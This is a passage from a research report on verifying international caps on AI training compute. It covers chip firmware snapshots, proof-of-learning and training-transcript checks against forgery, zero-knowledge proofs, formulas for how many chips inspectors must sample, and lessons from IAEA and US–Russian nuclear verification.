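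A third party could run the cluster, or the two sides could oversee it jointly. Because the cluster has to repeat parts of the original training, it may need a separate set of machines for each type of AI chip, and Shavit concedes that keeping these clusters compatible could be hard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) endorses the same arrangement and concludes that repeating part of a run in a mutually trusted data centre could verify practically all of its properties. It rates snapshots saved by the chips themselves as moderately feasible, within one to five years.

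### Re-running parts of a run

The tests that the cluster would run build on a method for settling who owns a model. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) considered a thief who claims to have trained a stolen model. Only the real developer would have the checkpoints from training. The developer saves the weights every *k* steps and lists the data used in between. A verifier loads one checkpoint, *W*ᵢ, repeats the next *k* steps with the listed data, and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint, *W*ᵢ₊ₖ. The segment passes if the distance between the two sets of weights is below a set tolerance.

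The tolerance allows for hardware noise, which builds up over a run. Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run with the same data, order and starting weights. The two finished models were 96% as far apart as two models trained independently. When they repeated a single step, the error was about 0.1% on the same scale. Software settings meant to make training repeatable lowered the whole-run figure only to 57%, and they did not help with the larger ResNet-50. Comparing segments instead of whole runs keeps the error small enough to distinguish a genuine segment from an unrelated one, even with only one checkpoint per pass through the data.

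To save compute, the verifier re-runs only the segments where the weights changed most, because a forger who skips the work has to change the weights a lot in at least one segment. The verifier also tests whether the starting weights look random. In experiments, this test detected as few as seven steps of earlier training in ResNet-20 and a single step in ResNet-50. Other researchers later forged transcripts that passed these early checks.

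### A harder kind of proof

A government that has broken a compute cap is better placed to cheat than a thief with a stolen model. It carried out the training itself, so it has all the true checkpoints and needs to alter only the parts that would incriminate it. It may also be willing to spend more. Proof-of-Learning succeeds if forging a transcript costs as much as training the model, because a thief then gains nothing by forging it, but a government might pay twice the cost of a forbidden run to keep it secret.

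Shavit calls the stricter requirement Proof-of-Training-Transcript. The procedure must accept a true transcript almost every time and reject one whose data or settings differ substantially from the truth, unless the forger uses more than some amount of compute. Designers should make that amount as large as they can. The procedure must also take little compute to run. Shavit left finding a secure procedure to others but suggested some parts it might use.

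Inspectors would need to check a run's starting weights, because a Prover could report a single run of 10²⁷ FLOP as twenty runs of 5 × 10²⁵, each starting where the previous one ended and each under a cap of 10²⁶. Shavit would require all starting weights to come from a public random-number generator and a short number called a seed. Inspectors could repeat that calculation, and a seed is far too short to conceal a trained model. But developers often have honest reasons to continue training an existing model, so Jia and colleagues require a proof for the earlier model too. A cap could then apply to the total compute along the chain.

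The scheme also uses pre-commitment. At the start of a run, the firmware would record a hash of the settings and of all the data batches the Prover plans to use. The Prover doesn't yet know what the weights will be at any later step or when the chip will take a snapshot, so it can't commit to a false history designed to end in the right shard.

Reinforcement learning undermines this defence. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The training data are the model's own attempts, so nobody can list them in advance. Shavit writes that it is not obvious how to extend pre-commitment to this case. This gap matters more now that developers use reinforcement learning heavily to teach language models to reason. It could also give cheaters a reason to describe ordinary training as reinforcement learning.

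Another weakness is that inspectors see only one shard, so a Prover might build a false model around a genuine shard, with whatever weights it liked everywhere else. Shavit argues that this would be about as hard as forging a whole run, because the invented parts would need a believable training history of their own, but he has no proof. The Verifier has an advantage because the Prover must commit to a transcript without knowing which tests it will face, and inspectors can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

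### Experiments on GPT-2

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tested defences of this kind on the slightly narrower problem of proving what data produced a model. They trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 on 8.8 billion word fragments of web text in 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. By the six-FLOP rule, the run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about one 15-millionth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. They also tested published checkpoints from Pythia, a family of openly available models, with up to a billion weights.

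They found that a model briefly memorises the text it has just trained on. They measured this for a piece of text *d* and a checkpoint *W* as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on text held out of training − loss on *d*,

where loss is the model's prediction error. *M* was highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on *d*, and then gradually faded. Inspectors can therefore test whether each checkpoint came from the data listed for it without repeating any training. They sample 1% of the data and make four rounds of predictions. Predicting costs about a third as much as training, so the test takes roughly 1.3% of the run's compute. The memorisation was clearer in larger models but weaker towards the end of training.

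Choi and colleagues combined this test with a form of pre-commitment. The Prover hashes every item in the dataset and turns the hashes into a seed that sets both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one item would reshuffle the whole dataset, so a forger who lists a harmless dataset would have to present checkpoints that show memorisation in the wrong order. The defence also works when data arrive in several large batches, each with its own seed, but Choi and colleagues say it does not cover reinforcement learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the same gap.

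They then simulated four ways of cheating.

| Attack | What the Prover does | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another, to hide the second run's early data | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the data listed before the join |
| Interpolation | Smooths over such a jump with invented checkpoints that average the two ends | The invented checkpoints show no memory of their listed data |
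| Data addition | Trains on extra data and leaves them out of the transcript | An unusually large change in the weights, which re-running the segment confirms |
| Data subtraction | Lists data that the model never trained on | Too little memory of the listed data |

Data addition is the attack that matters most for a compute cap, but the low-compute memorisation test failed to detect it because inspectors cannot test a model's memory of text they don't know about. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% of computer code to one of the 18 segments, and the test showed no difference, though re-running the segment did. They acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data hidden in a few segments, so it cannot yet find copyright violations or planted backdoors.

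A cap is easier to check in this respect, because adding 50% to one segment in 18 raises total compute by less than 3%. A Prover that wanted to hide half of a run's compute would have to falsify most or all of the segments, and inspectors would probably find this by re-running a few at random. If half the segments were false, five random checks would miss them all only about 3% of the time. But the re-running takes more than 1.3% of the original compute, since repeating even one of the 18 segments takes 5.6%. A longer run with more checkpoints would reduce that share.

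The experiments leave several other attacks open. A Prover might combine methods, for instance by omitting some of the listed data to disguise extra data in the same segment. It might also report a higher learning rate than it used, to make suspiciously large weight changes look normal. Choi and colleagues let the Verifier see the data, code and weights, and left secrecy to future work. They suggest that a Verifier without suitable machines could ask the Prover to repeat a segment and save more closely spaced checkpoints, then narrow the search until the remaining part was small enough for the Verifier to check itself.

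### Better re-running since 2024

A loose tolerance makes forgery easier, and a trusted cluster may not have the same chips as the Prover. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) removed the tolerance in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. They trained at a higher precision than the target, rounded the intermediate results and shared some of the rounding decisions with the auditor. Three different Nvidia chips then produced exactly the same weights for ResNet-50 and for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights.

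In the *SciCheck* (2026) design, the trainer first publishes a hash of the checkpoints on a public ledger. The ledger then generates the random number that picks which segments to re-run, so the trainer can't prepare those segments in advance. The trainer can also delete the checkpoints that were not picked, so it never needs to store more than one full pass through the data plus the segments already chosen.

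Among these works, *Training Witnesses* by Liu and Sharma (2026) tests re-running at the largest scale, on language models of up to 2 billion weights. At every training step, their software records hashes of the data and a fingerprint of the weights in a signed chain, so that altering one record would break the chain. To make the fingerprint, it multiplies the weights by a small fixed table of numbers and hashes the result. Liu and Sharma prove that a false update must alter many weights at once to leave the fingerprint unchanged, which makes it easier to find. The software then repeats a random 1% of the steps. If a trainer cheated on 500 steps, the chance that none of them would be repeated is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

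Liu and Sharma reported near-certain detection of any data tampering large enough to corrupt a model. They also found, in agreement with the earlier result, that the statistical test from Choi and colleagues could not reliably detect added data. On two linked H100 chips, their system made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory. This is a large improvement on checkpoint-based methods, but the slowdown is close to the 20% that Shavit thought developers would resist. The software records each batch as the model trains on it and needs no full list of the data at the start. The approach might therefore suit reinforcement learning better, but Liu and Sharma tested it only on ordinary training on text.

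The system's security assumptions are a bigger obstacle to using it in a treaty. Liu and Sharma wanted to make published research more trustworthy, and the fast version of their system depends on a deliberately scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own computer. They assume that the trainer cannot copy or alter this program. That may be reasonable for an academic laboratory, but a state's intelligence services would have far more resources to attack it. The certificate also covers only the run that the trainer submits, so inspectors would still need snapshots from the chips to find undisclosed runs.

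### Proving the arithmetic

A zero-knowledge proof could make the trusted cluster unnecessary. This cryptographic method lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could prove that it had carried out every training step correctly on data and weights whose hashes it had already published. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), existing systems can prove individual steps and combine the proofs into a single certificate for a whole run.

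This method is hard to scale because the developer has to prove every one of a very large number of training steps. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that one leading system takes about 15 minutes to prove a single step for VGG-11, an older image-recognition network. At that rate, the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 experiment would take about six months, and the leading language models are far larger. A faster system that Liu and Sharma cite takes just under a second per step for a network of 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with a trillion weights would need about a day per step.

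Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by proving only how the finished model performs. The developer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion, and the auditor could check the proof in under half a second. This method would help enforce a rule on what a model can do, but it cannot enforce a compute cap because it does not show how much compute went into the model.

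Researchers disagree about how long full proofs of training will remain impractical. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that zero-knowledge verification could work for the largest models. They noted that governments that set compute thresholds rely on developers to report their own figures because they have no technical way to verify training. In October, Liang and colleagues wrote that proving every step of a large language model's training was still impractical with current techniques.

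### Chips outside the scheme

AI chips also run climate simulations and other heavy calculations that have no weights to copy. Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to tell such work from training. If owners had to account for every chip's memory with a training transcript, an owner running a climate model could not comply. He also wanted to spare universities and small research groups from having to keep transcripts. He therefore concluded that some chips would have to be exempt until someone found a reliable test.

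Because of the exemption, inspectors could conclude only that no forbidden run took place on the chips that the Prover had opened to monitoring. Undeclared chips are a separate gap. If a country had a million chips as fast as an H100 and exempted 5% of them, those 50,000 chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 23 days at full speed. Limiting the links between exempt chips would make this harder, but Shavit did not work out a way for inspectors to check later how the owner had connected them. He hoped Verifiers could use their bargaining power to bring more chips under monitoring over time.

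Running finished models for customers is easier to verify. A chip doing this work also holds weights, so its firmware can take snapshots that inspectors can trace to a known model. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) offers a way to check such work without identifying the model. It describes procedures for checking a whole data centre for compartmentalisation, a property that running models naturally has and frontier training necessarily lacks. Chips that train one model must keep exchanging results, which copies of a finished model don't need to do when they serve customers.

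*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a draft on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, proposes collecting evidence from the network cables instead of the chips. Devices on the cables would record the traffic, and an air-gapped facility would later check random samples of it. This would avoid the need to trust the firmware. The system is also meant to distinguish training from running models. In the comments on a forum version, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objected that a government could still build data centres without the inspectors knowing. The author agreed, and replied that tracking the chips was very important but outside the proposal's scope.

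## How many chips would inspectors have to check?

One snapshot is enough for inspectors to start tracing a forbidden run, so they only need to pick enough chips at random that at least one of them probably took part. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them spent the past month on a forbidden run. Each chip picked has a 1% chance of being one of the 1,000, so if inspectors pick 230 chips, the chance that they miss the run is 0.99²³⁰, or about 10%.

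### The sampling formula

Shavit generalises this calculation to runs and stockpiles of any size. His formula uses seven inputs to calculate *s*, the number of chips inspectors must check in each monitoring period.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the worldwide example below |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | Size of the run to be caught, in FLOP | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| *C* | Number of chips that inspectors sample from | 10 million |
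| *a* | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day | 2.6 × 10²⁰, three times an H100 |
| *T* | Length of the run in days | 30 |
| *T*ₘ | Length of a monitoring period in days | 30 |
| *f* | Average number of snapshots a chip saves per day | 0.1 |
| *p* | Chance of catching the run | 0.9 |

One chip performs *aT* FLOP in *T* days, so the run needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips. That is at least *H*/(*aTC*) of the *C* chips in the stockpile.

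A chip from the run provides evidence only if it saved a snapshot. Because snapshots come at random moments, the chance that a chip saves none in *T*ₘ days is e^(−*f·T*ₘ). With the values in the table that is 5%, so 95% of the chips in the run hold at least one. The chance that a single inspection turns up evidence is therefore

*x* = (*H* / (*aTC*)) × (1 − e^(−*f·T*ₘ)).

Each inspection misses with probability 1 − *x*. Inspectors check *s* chips in every monitoring period, and a run of *T* days covers *T*/*T*ₘ periods, so the chance that all the inspections miss is (1 − *x*)^(*sT*/*T*ₘ). For inspectors to catch the run with probability *p*, this must be no more than 1 − *p*. Taking natural logarithms and solving for *s* gives Shavit's formula:

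*s* ≥ [ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *x*)] × *T*ₘ/*T*.

For small *x*, ln(1 − *x*) is almost exactly −*x*, the length of the run cancels out, and the formula becomes

chips checked per day ≈ ln(1/(1 − *p*)) × *aC* / (*H* × (1 − e^(−*f·T*ₘ))).

Here *aC* is the FLOP that all the chips together can perform in a day, so *aC*/*H* is the number of forbidden runs they could complete in a day if they did nothing else. With the values in the table, inspectors must check about 2.4 chips for each of those runs. Doubling the world's computing capacity doubles the number of chips they must check, and raising the threshold tenfold cuts it by 90%.

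Because *T* cancels out, a cheat gains little by using fewer chips for longer. Inspectors are less likely to pick one of those chips in any one month, but they have more months in which to do it. Shavit calculates that stretching a run to 100 times its length lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using many chips briefly, so that most save no snapshot, is worse for the cheat. A chip used for one day has only a 9.5% chance of holding a snapshot, but finishing in a day takes 30 times as many chips as finishing in a month, so about three times as many chips end up holding evidence.

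### An agency the size of the IAEA

Shavit applies the formula to the world's stock of chips. His example is a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the size of GPT-4's. He assumes a stock of ten million chips, more than five times the 2022 total, to allow for several years of growth. The run would occupy 1,273 of them for 30 days, and about one inspection in 8,300 would find evidence of it. Inspectors would have to check 19,000 chips a month, or about 232,000 a year, which is 2.3% of the stock.

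He supposes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners sent them to a central site. At that rate, 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. That pace of four or five chips per working day is a guess, because nobody has done this job. It also covers only the work of checking chips. A sampled chip would hold about three hashes from the past month, so the agency would collect some 700,000 a year. Many would come from the same runs, but other staff would still have to match them to transcripts and operate the trusted cluster that tests those transcripts.

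The comparison with the IAEA depends on the threshold. One treaty draft published in 2023 set its limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. A training run of that size needs only 129 of the chips in the example for a month, and inspectors would have to check 2.3 million chips a year to catch it. That is nearly a quarter of the world's AI chips. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, the work would take 2,300 inspectors, eight times as many as the IAEA has.

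The parties could do fewer inspections if they accepted a lower chance of detection. A 50% chance of catching a run takes 30% as many inspections as a 90% chance, while a 99% chance takes twice as many as a 90% chance. Whether 50% is enough to deter a state depends on how much it expects to lose if caught. If inspectors wanted evidence within a week of a run's end instead of a month, only half the chips in the run would hold a recent snapshot, and the number of inspections would nearly double.

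### Runs just over the limit, and shared runs

The 90% figure applies to runs of at least 2*H*. Only snapshots from after the first *H* FLOP are evidence of a violation, because the developer could have stopped at that point, and the formula assumes that the run continues for at least another *H*. By the same arithmetic, inspectors would have about a 21% chance of catching a run of 1.1*H*, a 68% chance for 1.5*H*, and a 99% chance for 3*H*.

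Shavit points out that inspectors can halve *H* in the formula to keep the intended threshold, which doubles the number of inspections. In his example, a strict limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then require 4.6 million inspections a year. He also suggests that missing a violation of less than double the limit may not matter much, because a model's error falls slowly as compute grows. That is reasonable if the limit is a rough proxy for danger, but it may not reassure a government that suspects its rival of always staying just under 2*H*.

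Several owners might also split a run. Suppose ten firms each own a million of the ten million chips, and each contributes a tenth of the forbidden run. Inspectors who check 1,900 of one firm's chips a month would have a 90% chance of catching a run the firm did alone, but only a 21% chance of catching its part in the shared one. The chance of catching the shared run returns to 90% if they check all ten firms at that rate, which takes the same 19,000 chips a month as before.

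Shavit therefore recommends treating all the world's chip owners as a single Prover. This matters most between states, since a government could order its firms to cooperate. If a few countries inspected only one another, their guarantee would be weaker, because a member could do most of a training run on chips in a country outside the agreement.

### What the formula gives for 2026

The ten million fast chips in the 2023 example are equivalent to 30 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. Inspectors would have to sample from all the chips sold, since an owner can install a stored chip at any time.

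The total for the end of 2026 has to be estimated from growth rates. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would take 20 million to about 52 million. The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new that year, and Epoch AI finds that sales of new capacity are growing about 2.5-fold a year. That implies about 33 million more in 2026 and a similar total of 53 million. A round figure of 50 million is uncertain by perhaps a factor of two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a range that wide, leaves out smaller chip designers and does not subtract retired chips.

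The table shows how many chips inspectors would have to check each year at four thresholds, with the other values the same as in the example. Dividing each number by 1,000 gives the number of inspectors.

| Threshold *H* (FLOP) | 2023 example: 30 million H100s | End of 2025: 20 million | End of 2026: about 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2.3 million | 1.5 million | 3.8 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 232,000 | 154,000 | 386,000 |
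| 10²⁶ | 22,900 | 15,300 | 38,200 |
| 10²⁷ | 2,300 | 1,500 | 3,800 |

The world's computing capacity seems to have passed the level in the 2023 example during 2026. Catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would now take nearly 400 inspectors, so the agency would still be on the scale of the IAEA. Enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 3,800 inspectors.

These figures assume that each H100-equivalent performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Developers increasingly use 8-bit numbers, and halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. A cheat who trained entirely in 8-bit arithmetic could therefore do the same run on about half as many chips, and inspectors would have to roughly double the number they check. At a more realistic 30% of rated speed, a run needs more than three times as many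 chips and inspectors can check 70% fewer, but they would be unwise to count on a cheat being inefficient.

The largest training runs are far above most of these thresholds. Epoch AI warns that it has little data on closed models after early 2025, so the size of the largest runs also has to be estimated. In June 2025 the biggest AI data centre had the capacity of 300,000 H100s, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months, which implies about 1.7 million by December 2026. The largest data centre in November was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which the company planned to expand to about 1.4 million. A cluster of that size, running for three months at 30% of its rated speed, would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Extrapolating from past training runs gives a similar estimate. Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, which implies 4 to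 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, starting from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ in early 2023.

Four inspectors could do the sampling needed to catch runs of this size worldwide, with *H* set at 10²⁷ so that the guarantee covers anything above 2 × 10²⁷. But a limit that stayed at 10²⁵ would need about 1,000 inspectors by the end of 2027 if capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year. If the parties halved the limit every year to compensate for algorithms that get more out of each FLOP, the number of inspections would rise more than fivefold annually. If they raised it in step with the largest runs, inspections would fall by about 40% a year, but each new limit would allow models that the old one had forbidden.

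Inspectors could reach most of the chips by visiting relatively few sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that 86 sites hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. If 200 sites held nearly all of it, visiting each one monthly would take 2,400 visits a year. At the 2026 figure for 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would check about 160 chips on each visit. The formula covers only chips on the list, so a chip that its owner never declared would have no chance of being picked.

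### Baker's estimate

Baker asked whether states would tolerate the cost of chip inspections, judging by what they already accept from the IAEA. He assumed that a serious violation would need between 10,000 and 100,000 chips for a year, and that inspectors would have to find them among 2.5 billion. To have a 90% chance of detection, inspectors would have to check 580,000 chips a year if the violation used 10,000 chips, or 58,000 if it used 100,000.

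Baker's range includes the 232,000 in Shavit's example, but this is largely a coincidence. Baker used a slight variant of the same formula, and the results differ only because he chose different inputs. His stockpile is 250 times as large, which alone would multiply the number of inspections by 250. But his smaller violation takes 3.65 million chip-days, against about 38,000 in Shavit's example, which divides the number by 96. His chips also have a whole year to save a snapshot, so nearly all of them hold one, which lowers the result by another 5%. Multiplying 232,000 by 250, dividing by 96 and taking off 5% gives roughly 580,000.

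Both of Baker's assumptions are far from the facts of 2026, and they skew the number of inspections in opposite directions. He meant 2.5 billion chips to be an extremely cautious figure, and it is about 125 times the 20 million AI chips that Epoch AI says the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025. With 20 million chips, his formula gives between 460 and 4,600 inspections a year. But his smallest violation, 10,000 chips running for a year, is very large. On H100s, it would amount to about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For comparison, Baker cites PaLM, a 2022 Google language model that took 6,000 chips two months to train. That is 1,000 chip-years, a tenth of his smallest violation, and catching a run that size would take ten times as many inspections as his upper figure.

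Baker reports that the IAEA carried out 2,900 nuclear inspections in the field in 2019 and 2020, and estimates that its inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year. The inspections are visits, so they are best compared with the number of data centres and chip factories. He cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide and presumes that far fewer hold advanced AI chips, so the number of visits could be similar to the IAEA's.

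The 140,000 items are the closer comparison for chips, but this number is an estimate, not an IAEA statistic. It assumes that inspectors take a full inventory at 80% of about 700 nuclear facilities and examine 250 items at each. Baker's range for chips runs from 0.4 to 4 times that number. He treats costs up to ten times the IAEA's as "roughly similar", so his conclusion that states could bear them covers a wide range. Catching runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 would take 3.8 million inspections, 27 times the 140,000 estimate, which is too many by this standard.

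Baker also argues that inspection costs would stay in proportion to the economy as the number of chips grew. With 2.5 billion chips at $1,000 each, the world would already be spending $2.5 trillion on them, so the stock could double only if the economy grew. In 2026 the world was still far short of that point. Epoch AI puts annual spending on AI chips and data centres at nearly $1 trillion, almost 1% of world output, and capacity can grow 2.6-fold in a year while the economy grows by a few per cent. Until chip spending takes up much more of the economy, the cost of inspections to enforce a fixed limit will rise faster than world output.

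Inspections also interrupt work. Nuclear power accounts for about 0.4% of world output, so if each plant loses two days a year to inspectors, the world loses 0.002% of its output. For AI, Baker assumes that checking one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. Even if AI chips produced all of the world's output, the loss would be 0.006%, about three times the nuclear figure. The figure of 100 could be much too low for a chip taken from a training run, because the chips work in step and removing one could stop tens of thousands. An operator could limit the disruption by keeping spare chips ready to take over, or by letting inspectors collect the chip when the run next paused.

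## What does the record of nuclear verification show, and does it carry over to AI?

Baker's cost estimates come from a larger study of whether the methods used to verify compliance with nuclear treaties could also work for treaties on AI. He chose the nuclear case because states have more than fifty years of experience with nuclear verification, under more than a dozen agreements that require it. He wrote the study mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. He considers only rules on training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips, and does not address whether states should adopt such rules.

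He reviews treaties that stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, treaties that limit the American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests.

### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep nuclear weapons. All other members commit never to make them but may run nuclear power stations. The IAEA concentrates on tracking uranium and plutonium because bomb material is harder to obtain than a bomb design.

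The agency calls its checks safeguards, and states accept them through a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which follows a standard template. Each state declares its facilities that hold nuclear material, except mines, mills and some waste sites, and requires the operators of the declared facilities to keep accounts of what arrives, leaves and stays. Even a false declaration helps, because detailed false claims are easier to disprove than vague ones.

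Inspectors then compare the accounts with the material. They count containers, weigh them, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. They make quick measurements of many containers to catch a state that has emptied a few, and precise measurements of a random sample to catch one that has taken a little from each of many. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting the loss of the most sensitive material, about the same level that Shavit chose for his chip samples. Between visits, video cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has touched stored material.

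IAEA inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, and sometimes at random. The agency chose these intervals to detect a loss before the state could finish a weapon. It tries to detect the loss of roughly one bomb's worth of material, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of the explosive isotope in highly enriched uranium. Critics think a bomb could need only an eighth to half as much, and that modern centrifuges have made the intervals too long. If the agency cannot resolve a serious discrepancy, it reports the state to the United Nations, and other governments decide what to do.

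### Counting missiles and listening for explosions

The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance directly, without an international agency. For their first agreements, the SALT I accords of 1972, the only agreed method was national technical means, which meant each side's own satellites and other remote sensors. The Soviet government had rejected inspections because it feared espionage.

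The Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections in the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. START I in 1991 and New START in 2010 applied similar checks to long-range weapons. Each side told the other where its missiles and bombers were, and inspectors visited a sample of the sites. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the two governments exchanged lists of how many warheads each missile carried, gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier, and could each make 18 short-notice inspections a year.

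In ten of those inspections, the inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads. The hosts opened the missile's front end and laid a soft cover over the warheads to hide their design. Inspectors under the INF Treaty faced a harder problem, because the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 missile looked alike from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. The two countries also stationed teams of 30 monitors outside a few missile assembly plants. The monitors never entered, but they checked every outgoing object large enough to hold a banned missile.

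Test bans need the least cooperation to verify, because a nuclear explosion can be detected from far away. A network of about 300 stations detects vibrations in the ground, sea and air, and samples the air for radioactive particles. Analysts use the data to work out where the explosion happened. The treaty that created the network, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, has never entered into force because several states that must ratify it have not done so, but the United States and other governments paid for the stations anyway.

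### A good record with few tests

When Baker wrote in 2023, the strongest widely used verification system for each kind of nuclear treaty had no known major failure. He knew of at most a few serious attempts to evade these systems, and they had detected all of those attempts.

| Treaties | Strongest system | Known tests of that system | Record of earlier systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | Comprehensive safeguards plus the Additional Protocol, which lets the IAEA look for undeclared activity | Iran's undeclared activities, which inspectors detected | Comprehensive safeguards alone missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria |
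| US–Soviet/Russian arms limits | Data exchange, inspections and national technical means | One alleged secret violation, by Russia, which the United States detected | With satellites and little else, several disputed accusations |
| Test bans | About 300 monitoring stations | North Korea's six known tests, all detected | With states' own sensors, one unexplained event in 1979 |

The Additional Protocol is nearly untested, because Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying it. The IAEA asked to take samples at three suspected sites there and found man-made uranium particles at all three, but it could not establish exactly what Iran had done. The agency is also slow to clear states of suspicion. In 2021 it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force had undeclared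 material or activities.

Similarly, neither Washington nor Moscow is widely thought to have tried the most serious violation of their treaties, keeping far more long-range weapons than allowed. The one serious allegation concerned a Russian missile that breached the INF Treaty. The United States accused Russia about five years after Russia began developing the missile, but roughly two years before it finished testing. Five years after the accusation, Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet total before the treaty. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate. Detecting the violation did not save the treaty, however, and the United States left it.

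The small number of attempts to cheat could mean that verification deterred the parties or that they had little wish to cheat, and the record cannot show which. It also omits undiscovered violations. Baker thinks there are few of these, because a state that builds a bomb for deterrence or prestige usually wants others to know about it, and new governments sometimes reveal their predecessors' secrets.

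The comprehensive safeguards agreements have the clearest record, because states did try to evade them. In about fifty years, no state is known to have diverted a significant quantity of material from a safeguarded facility, and no state has acquired nuclear weapons while a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal several years before it had nuclear weapons, after inspectors found it had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Other governments with weapons programmes mostly left their declared material alone and built secret facilities, which inspectors had almost no means of finding.

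### Why the gap existed, and what Iraq changed

The comprehensive agreements were never meant to find secret facilities. Experts offer several explanations, although Baker notes that they give little evidence. Negotiators may have expected national intelligence agencies to find and report such facilities, or thought that few countries could build a complete supply chain for bomb material in secret. The IAEA also had no good way to look for one, and governments would not have let inspectors roam their territory. According to the agency's own history, states would once have regarded even short-notice inspections as "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty".

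Commercial fears shaped the agreements too. Major uranium producers opposed safeguards on mining, and Japan pressed for especially strict secrecy rules for inspectors. Countries without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear-weapon states offered to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants.

The assumption about intelligence agencies proved wrong in Iraq. The outside world learned that Iraq had come close to making nuclear weapons only after a US-led coalition defeated it in 1991. Part of the secret programme had operated in buildings next to facilities that the IAEA was inspecting. Rafael Grossi, who later became the agency's director general, said that "what Chernobyl was to safety, Iraq was to safeguards".

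The IAEA could make some changes at once because it decided that its existing agreements already allowed them. It began taking environmental samples, studying satellite images and asking for the designs of new facilities earlier. Wider access required each state to accept a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, whose template dates from 1997. More than half of the states without nuclear weapons had accepted it by 2023, but many had not.

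States that accept the protocol must report more of their activities, including centrifuge manufacturing and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit nearly any location in the country, usually with 24 hours' notice, to swab surfaces and test for nuclear particles. If the IAEA concludes that a state has no undeclared facilities, it relaxes its routine checks there, which gives states a reason to sign. Under the older agreements, the agency could ask for a special inspection of a suspect site, but states generally thought this appropriate only when the agency already had credible evidence. It made no such inspection in Syria after Israel bombed a suspected reactor there.

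The protocol did not make the IAEA good at finding suspicious sites on its own. Baker counts four countries where it investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies, while in Iraq it had special powers from the UN Security Council after the war. He suggests that inspectors add credibility, because other governments may dismiss an intelligence report as propaganda but find it harder to dismiss uranium particles that an international laboratory has identified.

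### Baker's argument

Baker asks which objections states raised against nuclear verification and which of them would also obstruct verification through AI chips. He focuses on secrecy, cost and the lack of precedent. He calls a problem manageable if states adopted a nuclear verification system that worked despite a similar or greater difficulty.

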